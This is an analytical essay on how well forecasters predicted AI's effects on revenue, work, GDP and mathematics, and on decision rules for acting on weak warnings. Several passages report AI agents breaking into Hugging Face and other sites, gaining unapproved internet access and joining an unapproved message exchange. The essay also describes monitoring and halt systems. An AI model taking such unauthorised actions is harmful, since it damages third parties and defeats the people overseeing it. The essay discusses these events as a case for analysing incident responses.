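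## Forecasts of AI's economic and social effects

The effects of an AI advance ought to be easier to forecast than the advance itself. Teams forecast COVID-19 deaths better than cases because people died weeks after infections that forecasters could already see. A new AI model likewise takes months or years to spread through offices, so anyone who has seen the model has some warning of its effects. Forecasters have made enough scored predictions since late 2024 for a rough test of this idea.

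### Revenue, use at work and public concern

Todd's review and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* report results for these forecasts. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year.

| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
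| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |

The 421 people who forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 also made the first revenue forecast. They were close on most of the benchmarks, but revenue was nearly twice their median forecast. Many of those who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. By December 2024, the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion. If the forecasters had expected the same growth from the correct figure, their median would have been about $22 billion, still more than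 a quarter too low.

These forecasters, then, found AI's effects harder to predict than its technical progress. The same was true of the scenario *AI 2027*. It expected AI to improve faster than it did, yet put the largest company's revenue at little more than half of what Anthropic was earning, so it must have underestimated how much customers would pay for models of a given ability. Todd, by contrast, now thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high. As with early sales in the Bass model, fast revenue growth is a poor guide to where revenue will level off.

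The forecast of AI use at work came from the LEAP expert panel. Todd calls the result a share of tasks, but the question, reproduced in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, was about hours. Estimates for 2024 ranged from about 3.4% to 4.1%, so the panel's median of 4% for 2025 implied little or no growth. The panel expected 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

Public concern rose much less than forecasters expected. It had been about 0.4% in late 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate than 2%. Some forecasters who gave the highest figures expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push AI up the list of public concerns.

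### Who was right about GDP, and why

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, writing in October 2026, agrees that there hasn't been one. This was easy to forecast correctly because GDP and total employment change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from a 2022 tournament, on subjects from nuclear weapons to AI. Two mechanical rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues", beat the individual superforecasters and specialists, partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities.

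Superforecasters and specialists both did badly at forecasting AI benchmarks. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so a habit of expecting slow technological change can't explain both errors. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast 0.32 million.

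*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of recent economic data, covering evidence up to early 2026. American GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to about 62% in February 2026, continuing a long decline due in large part to ageing. The clearest sign of an AI effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. The forecast of no large effect was therefore right for the whole economy, but it may have missed an effect on people starting their careers.

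The forecast that AI would have "no visible effect yet" on GDP was almost certain to be correct. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that AI will make American GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, which adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study are uncertain about average growth in the late 2020s by about 1.5 percentage points either way. Nobody could pick out an effect a tenth that size from GDP figures, so the forecast would have been correct whether Penn Wharton's estimate was right or AI was having no effect.

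Some forecasters must have been right for the wrong reason. For example, at the start of 2025 two people could each have given a 2% chance of AI having a large effect on GDP by the end of 2026, but for different reasons. Ann thought AI would probably improve slowly. She gave fast progress a 5% chance, but thought it would have a 40% chance of producing a large effect. Ben gave fast progress a 50% chance, but thought it would have only a 4% chance of producing a large effect by then, because companies take years to reorganise around a new tool.

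AI then improved fast and no large effect followed. Ann had given that outcome a 3% chance (5% × 60%) and Ben 48% (50% × 96%). Scoring only their GDP forecasts would rate them equally. Their forecasts for 2027 should now be very different, because by Ann's reasoning a large effect is quite likely, while by Ben's it is still a long way off.

Like Ben, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues most often cited slow adoption to explain why powerful AI might add little to growth, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Slow adoption is a better reason to expect little growth than slow progress in AI, though forecasts of the delay between ability and use are unstable. Sarma and colleagues describe two surveys of AI researchers, taken a year apart. Between them, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for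 the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The implied delay between the two dates therefore shrank from 104 years to 69.

### The chance of an advance and the chance of its effects

Ann and Ben's calculations left out one possibility, that the effect might happen without the advance. With $A$ for the advance and $E$ for the effect, the full rule is

$$P(E)=P(A)\,P(E\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(E\mid\text{not }A)$$

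Here $P(E\mid A)$ is the chance of the effect if the advance happens. If a forecaster gets that right but misjudges the chance of the advance, then

$$\text{error in }P(E)=\text{error in }P(A)\times\big[P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid\text{not }A)\big]$$

How much damage the mistake does depends on the bracket. The damage is small in a survey by Karger and colleagues, who asked economists to forecast average GDP growth in 2025–29 under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any five-day freelance programming job. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

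| AI progress by 2030 | Average chance | Median growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The growth forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by probability, average 2.5%, which matches the economists' overall forecast. If the chance of rapid progress were 50%, and the chances of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, the average would rise only to 2.8%. An economist could badly misjudge the chance of rapid AI progress and still forecast growth almost as accurately, provided that 3.3% is about right for growth in the rapid scenario.

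Karger and colleagues split the total variance of economists' 2030 growth forecasts into its sources. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%. Almost all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. The survey may understate disagreement about AI's capabilities, since the rapid scenario has no upper limit and two economists could imagine very different machines under the same label. The economists also saw charts of past growth while they answered, which may have kept their forecasts close to past rates.

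### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics varied widely and were badly wrong about how soon a major advance would come. In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, called the subject "quite 'safe'" in a comment quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2026). He had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. According to the Chinese news article *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (凤凰网, 2026), Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, estimated that people and AI together would prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050. AI proved it about a month later.

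A hypothetical forecaster was asked in early summer whether most young mathematicians would feel less likely by autumn to stay in the profession. The forecaster thought the chance was 70% if AI solved a very famous problem and 2% if it didn't. The table shows the resulting forecast for different chances of AI solving such a problem, starting with the 5% that leading forecasters gave at the time for AI solving a Millennium problem that year.

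| Chance of the advance | Chance of the effect if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 5% |
| 5% | 35% | 4% |
| 50% | 70% | 36% |
| Certain | 70% | 70% |

If a forecaster gives the advance a 5% chance, halving the chance of the effect given the advance lowers the overall forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points. The forecaster could have understood young mathematicians perfectly and still have given an unhelpful forecast of 5%.

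AI's progress in mathematics quickly changed how early-career researchers saw their prospects. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Of these, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months. AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem only that September, and almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of further results on 6 October. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected AI to make an academic post harder to get.

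The survey spread through email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues say it is not rigorous data collection. No earlier survey shows how many young mathematicians become discouraged in an ordinary autumn, and those who feel less likely to stay may not leave.

In their written answers, respondents described changes in how people work. One student's laboratory presented unfinished work to a visitor, who then sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. Another respondent had published papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI and was "not proud of them". One feared that job candidates would now be expected to have dozens of papers. Respondents who liked AI and those who didn't both worried about the strain on journal reviewers, one of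 the few concerns they shared. One respondent wanted journals to refuse any paper whose author could not record a lecture explaining it.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that a published paper is no longer decisive evidence of its author's ability, because a language model can produce a decent result within an hour. They want departments to hire based on talks, discussion and oral exams.

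Someone who knew the advance was coming could have predicted most of this fairly easily. If a machine can produce papers easily, a paper is weaker evidence of its author's ability, and people whose careers depend on their next few papers have the most to lose. The longer-term effects are less obvious. One respondent found it equally plausible that universities would want more mathematicians, to keep up with AI, or fewer, because AI can do most of the work.

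### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Responses to an accident are another kind of effect. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, the training that rewards models for good results, for two weeks. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The immediate cause this time was that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In October, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), OpenAI said it would no longer train its models on the live internet.

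Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now also requires a review and a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

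A halt, new rules and legal action also followed some well-known disasters in other industries.

| | Deepwater Horizon oil spill | Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | April 2010 | October 2018 and March 2019 | July 2026 |
| Halt | Government suspended deepwater drilling, May 2010 | Regulators grounded the aircraft, March 2019 | OpenAI paused some training, August 2026 |
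| New rules | Government drilling rules, autumn 2010 | Act of Congress, December 2020 | OpenAI's own rules, by November 2026 |
| Government legal action | United States sued BP, December 2010 | United States charged Boeing, January 2021 | California sued OpenAI, November 2026 |

The resemblance is real but easy to overrate, because disasters become well known partly through the response to them. The first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people, and American regulators let the aircraft keep flying until a second one crashed. OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki in May and broke into an Australian government website in June, and neither event led to a publicly announced pause. A forecaster who expected the full sequence after every incident would have been wrong most of the time. The full sequence is a reasonable forecast after an incident has already become notorious, but its dates are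 very uncertain. The three legal actions came between four months and nearly two years after the incidents that prompted them.

The AI case also differs in that governments halted the drilling and the flights, while OpenAI halted its own training and wrote its own rules. The precedents would have been a poor basis for forecasting OpenAI's actions.

Nobody seems to have published a probability for any of these responses before July. The questions on forecasting sites concerned attacks and damage, not what a company or a state would do afterwards. Answering a question such as "If an AI company's agents attack another company, will a US state sue within six months?" doesn't require guessing when the attack will come, so anyone could have taken the time to work out an answer from the history of other industries.

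### Testing conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because most of their conditions are never met. If researchers collected 100 forecasts that each depended on an event with a 14% chance of happening, they could expect to score about 14 of them.

One way round this is to choose the conditions carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts on AI risk to build "conditional trees", chains of questions in which each answer affects the chance of what follows. An event is worth watching for if it would raise someone's estimate of a catastrophe from 3% to 20%, but not if it would raise it only to 3.1%. The method helps find useful questions but doesn't show whether the answers are right.

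Researchers can also check whether a set of forecasts is consistent without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives an advance a 50% chance, some effect an 80% chance if the advance happens, and that effect a 30% chance overall. The first two forecasts imply a 40% chance that both happen, so the effect must have at least a 40% chance overall. Someone could sell the forecaster a $1 bet on both happening for 40 cents, buy a $1 bet on the effect from the forecaster for 30 cents, and make at least 10 cents whatever happens. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

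*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the largest guaranteed profit of this kind to measure how inconsistent AI forecasts are. Language models were asked for the chances of events based on share prices. Their answers were often inconsistent, and more so when the events had more logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the inconsistency ten times worse. Both results count against using language models for conditional forecasting, which asks logically connected questions as part of a story.

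People make these mistakes too. Some economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a narrow overall range for growth, even though they gave a substantial chance of rapid AI progress and a wide range for growth if it happened. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists' answers were inconsistent in this way, though the curves the researchers fitted to the answers may have caused some of the inconsistencies. Superforecasters tended to be more consistent than the economists, and the general public less.

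*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, and proposes a way to make related forecasts agree without losing accuracy. But a consistent forecast can still be useless. For mathematics in 2026, an overall forecast of 5% was useless even though it was consistent with a 5% chance of an advance and a 70% chance of its effect.

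AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question over the summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. AI systems did worse on the Forecasting Research Institute's test of conditional questions, but that test is about a year old. Alexander reports that the institute expects to have a better measure in a few months.

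An accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action would achieve. Suppose a fifth of quarters are dangerous, with an 80% chance of a serious AI incident, and the rest are calm, with a 20% chance. A pause in training lowers the chance to 60% in a dangerous quarter and 15% in a calm one. Companies pause in half of the dangerous quarters but only 5% of the calm ones. The chance of an incident is then about 47% in quarters with a pause and 27% in quarters without one. A forecaster who gave those numbers would be right, but a reader might wrongly conclude that pauses cause incidents.

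The remedy is to ask separately about dangerous and calm quarters, and to do the same for any other circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome. Ten such circumstances, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. An AI system can work through them cheaply, and Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar. No one has yet studied how well it works.

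## Decisions when the start cannot be dated

An official warned of a 2% chance of war next month should expect a false alarm. Acting on the warning may still be sensible, depending on how much the action costs, how often it works and how bad the war would be.

### When a weak warning justifies action

Suppose a crisis will start with probability $p$ if nobody acts, and would cause a loss $L$. Acting costs $C$ and prevents a share $e$ of the crises that would otherwise happen. Without action, the expected loss is $pL$. With action, the official pays $C$ for certain and still faces an expected loss of $(1-e)pL$. Acting is better if

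$$C+(1-e)pL<pL\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,e\,L>C\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C}{eL}$$

Meteorologists use a simpler form of this rule, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. This form assumes that protection always works, so the threshold is $C/L$.

With a loss of 1,000, an effectiveness of 0.5 and a cost of 2, the threshold for acting is 0.4%. In a country that has been at peace for ten years, the monthly base rate of 0.2% is too low to justify action, because spending 2 would avert an expected loss of only 1. After a 2% warning, the same spending would avert an expected loss of 10, so acting is justified even though 98 in 100 such warnings will be false alarms.

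The table applies these figures to 150 long-peaceful countries, where about 3.6 wars would start in a year. The middle rows use the earlier estimates of how many onsets a newspaper-based forecast would catch at different cutoffs.

| Policy | Interventions | Cost | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the strongest warnings (12% of onsets caught) | 18 | 36 | 216 | 180 |
| Act on more warnings (44% caught) | 181 | 362 | 792 | 430 |
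| Act on still more (80% caught) | 690 | 1,380 | 1,440 | 60 |
| Act in every country every month | 1,800 | 3,600 | 1,800 | −1,800 |

Acting everywhere would lose money, but acting only where a forecast gives a warning would save money overall, even though fewer than 1% of its warnings are right. An official could easily go too far by acting on all 690 warnings in the third row. The roughly 500 that are not in the second row are right only about 0.26% of the time, so acting on them costs more than it saves. The average for all 690 hides this because it is slightly more than 0.4%, which seems to meet the threshold.

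The rule also assumes that the forecast is calibrated, as *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) points out. If wars follow "2%" warnings only 0.3% of the time, acting on them loses money. The effectiveness of the intervention matters just as much. If interventions worked one time in ten instead of one in two, the threshold would rise to 2%, and the policy in the second row would lose about 200. Few people know how well their own interventions work, partly because they intervene where the danger is greatest.

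A limited budget raises the threshold further, because money spent on a false alarm cannot be used in the next emergency. In the Philippines, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, releases funds ahead of a typhoon if there is more than a 50% chance that it will damage 80,000 houses in a given area. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data reviewed conflict models to see whether they could trigger aid in the same way. It found too little reason to rely on them alone, mainly because they predicted new conflicts poorly. Many of the models also forecast events as small as a single death in a month, which gives little idea of how much food or shelter people will need.

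### What preventing wars might save

Mueller and Rauh applied the same reasoning to their own forecasts. They assumed that each outbreak of conflict costs $100 billion in the long run, and that a month of intervention costs $1 billion and prevents one outbreak in four. The formula then gives a threshold of 4%, and the cutoff that minimised costs in their back-test was 4.7%. If intervention prevents only one outbreak in twenty, the formula gives 20%, and the best cutoff was close to that. This suggests that their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated at those levels.

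With the more effective interventions, a policymaker who followed the forecasts from 2005 to 2020 would have intervened in about 25 countries a month. Only 16% of these interventions would have come just before an onset, but the estimated saving was $13 trillion. With the less effective ones, the policymaker would have intervened about ten times a month, for an estimated saving of $1 trillion.

The weak point is the assumed cost of $100 billion per onset. Mueller and Rauh compare it with the Syrian civil war, which the World Bank estimated had cost $226 billion in lost output by the end of 2016. But the 2,112 onsets in their data include single deaths after a quiet month, and at $100 billion each they would have cost $211 trillion, nearly two years of world output. If the average onset cost $10 billion, the risk threshold for intervening would be 40%, about the risk in a country where fighting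 has only just stopped. Even with the original figures, most of the interventions went to countries recovering from conflict.

Waiting for a war to start before intervening still isn't a good policy. In their 2016 column, Mueller and Rauh estimated that governments that waited until a civil war had started would need three interventions for each success instead of five. They thought this improvement was too small to justify the delay, because stopping a war is much harder than preventing one.

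A later model also counts the wars that tend to follow the first one. In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) sort countries into 12 stages of risk and estimate how often countries move from one stage to another. They assume that a policy shifts those odds by 10%. On their middle assumptions, a dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence. A dollar spent at the height of the fighting returns $27. One reason is that acting early is much cheaper. In a country with Pakistan's population, a policy would cost $164 million a quarter at the fourth stage and $9.45 billion at the twelfth.

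These returns depend on the assumed 10%, which the researchers call conservative. If the true figure were 1%, the returns would be about a tenth as large, though still larger than the cost. Britain's Foreign Office commissioned a version of the model, described in *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, as a benchmark for its debates about which countries to prioritise.

### Assuming the trigger

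Planners can also ask what would follow if an event happened, without predicting when it will. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected projections of this kind for three months to a year ahead. Each round usually had four scenarios, which combined two values of one uncertain factor, such as how many people would get vaccinated, with two values of another, such as how fast a new variant would spread.

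*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) scores the hub's 14 public rounds of projections. Where researchers could check the assumptions, the true value fell between the two assumed values in 14 of 19 cases. New variants were the main problem. In seven rounds, a variant that nobody had included took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection, and made the rest of the projection irrelevant. The organisers cancelled the release of another round because Omicron arrived while they were preparing it.

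To judge the models separately from the assumptions, the researchers scored only the scenarios closest to what happened, and only up to the arrival of an unexpected variant. In those cases, the combined projection scored 39% better on hospital admissions than a forecast of no change. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome about 80% of the time, compared with about 42% for the typical single model.

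The projections were much worse at identifying the start of a wave, catching only 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were increasing. Their assumptions had turned out to be roughly right, so an unexpected trigger can't explain the failures. The Delta scenarios, for example, gave a good range for how easily the variant spread, but the projections missed the size and timing of the wave, partly because vaccine protection faded faster than expected. The projections for the first Omicron wave were very good. Early data from South Africa had helped the organisers choose the assumptions, and people's behaviour changed little over those three months.

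After Omicron, the organisers included a hypothetical variant that could evade immunity in four rounds, rather than waiting for a particular variant to appear. The researchers judged that no later variant made these rounds obsolete. The last three predicted further waves and their rough size, but were less accurate about their timing.

Projections can be useful even if they are all wrong in the same direction. If the projections with and without a booster campaign are both 30% too low, the estimated percentage of admissions that boosters would prevent is still correct. Two rounds of projections directly informed the American decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022.

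### Faster detection and standing buffers

If cases double every 3.5 days, a week's delay means four times as many cases when the response begins, whether officials spend that week deciding what to do or a laboratory spends it identifying the virus.

Faster detection doesn't require anyone to guess where a crisis will start. If it cut the loss from a crisis by 30%, it would be worth up to 0.6 per country per month with the figures used above (a loss of 1,000 and a monthly risk of 0.2%). A monitoring system that costs less than that pays for itself in every long-peaceful country, whereas preventive action at a cost of 2 doesn't. This is the strongest argument for surveillance of new pathogens over attempts to predict them. The argument is weaker for crises that do most of their damage at once, such as the collapse of a bank over a weekend, because a faster response can prevent little of the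 loss.

Buffers are a better protection against crises whose start cannot be dated. For example, regulators require banks to hold extra capital in good times, which the banks can use when losses come. If this capital reduced the damage from a crisis by 2% of GDP, it would be worth up to 0.8% of GDP over three years after a credit and asset-price boom, when the chance of a crisis is about 40%, but only 0.14% in normal times, when the chance is about 7%. A regulator can calculate this without knowing which year a crisis will start.

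A capital buffer can also help against a trigger that nobody had in mind. The Bank of England had been raising its buffer requirement for banks before the pandemic, and in March 2020 it cut the rate from 1% to zero so that they could keep lending. Òscar Jordà and colleagues studied 17 rich countries since 1870 and found no sign that those with better-capitalised banks had fewer crises, though those countries did recover faster. Capital therefore seems to have limited the damage once a crisis had begun.

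Public finances can also act as a buffer. Mueller and colleagues found that a stronger budget balance lowered the risk of violence, while cuts in public spending raised it. A government that builds this buffer by cutting services could therefore increase the risk.

### False alarms, ignored alarms and alarms that work

People stop listening to a system that is nearly always wrong. Acting on the 181 warnings in the second row of the table saves money in the long run, but in about one year in five all of them would be false alarms. An official with a two-year posting could reasonably conclude that the system was broken. One remedy is to match the response to the risk. With a loss of 1,000 and an effectiveness of 0.5, an embassy report that costs 0.5 is worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, but a peace mission that costs 50 needs a risk of 10%.

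A warning can also be specific and timely and still be ignored, as happened in Rwanda. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, cabled New York that an informant had told him of hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsi. Headquarters did not let him seize the weapons. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people. Two weeks into it, the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. A better forecast would probably not have changed this. In the rule above, one decision-maker bears both the cost and the loss, but foreign governments would have paid for an intervention, while Rwandans suffered the loss.

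Successful prevention makes a well-calibrated model appear to overstate risk. If interventions prevent half of the wars that would otherwise occur, war will follow warnings of a 2% risk only 1% of the time. Mueller and Rauh warn that a published forecast could also fulfil itself. Investors might leave, for example, or an armed group might strike first.

A fixed risk cutoff for intervention would help officials tell bad forecasts from successful prevention. They could compare countries just above the cutoff, where they intervened, with countries just below it, where the risk was nearly the same. But at a monthly risk of about 0.4%, countries just below the cutoff would have only about one onset in 250 country-months, so a clear answer would take many years.

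### Capability thresholds for AI

AI companies face a similar problem with dangerous abilities in their models. Several have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger precautions once a model reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" level and, above it, a "Critical" level. These frameworks mostly rely on detecting that a model has crossed a threshold rather than predicting when one will.

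A company can also act before it is sure. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported that OpenAI was preparing for its new models as if they had reached the High level. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for hacking. It tightened its rules without waiting for a firm result and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. These decisions fit the cost-loss rule, under which a modest probability is enough to justify acting if the possible loss is large.

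A model can cross a threshold between two tests. Suppose an ability doubles every $D$ days and the company tests every $T$ days. To be sure of an alarm before the ability reaches a dangerous level $X$, it has to set the alarm at

$$X\cdot 2^{-T/D}$$

METR estimates that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 129 days. If the dangerous ability grows at that rate, the alarm should be set at 62% of the dangerous level for tests every 90 days, and at 38% for tests every six months. These margins assume that growth doesn't speed up. If it does, they are too small, and a threefold jump from just below either alarm would pass the dangerous level before the next test. More frequent tests help only if they can detect the ability.

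Some rules are therefore based on the amount of computation used in training, which a company plans in advance. The safety policy Anthropic adopted in 2024 required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computation of the last one assessed, or after six months of further improvements. The EU's AI Act also uses a computation threshold. Forecasting when a model will cross such a threshold is easy, but computation is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

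A duty to report incidents works only if someone notices them. California's law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the law does not help while staff see an early sign but fail to recognise it, as happened at OpenAI before the July 2026 break-in. A prompt report could still warn other companies, as South Africa warned other countries about Omicron.

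In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different default, in which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Developers would have to argue convincingly what the next stage of training will produce, though they wouldn't have to predict when the next jump will come. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

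Continuous monitoring shortens the gap between tests. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement-learning and test runs in which its more capable models can use tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the runs themselves. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. This rightly puts the burden of proof on staff, since an unnecessary pause does far less harm than a missed escape.

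The sequence can therefore take an hour before anyone orders a halt, so the 35 seconds OpenAI needs to cut off a model's output adds little to the delay. An hour might have been fast enough in July, when more than 50 agents took a few hours to join the unapproved message exchange. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job now stops automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, if the monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.
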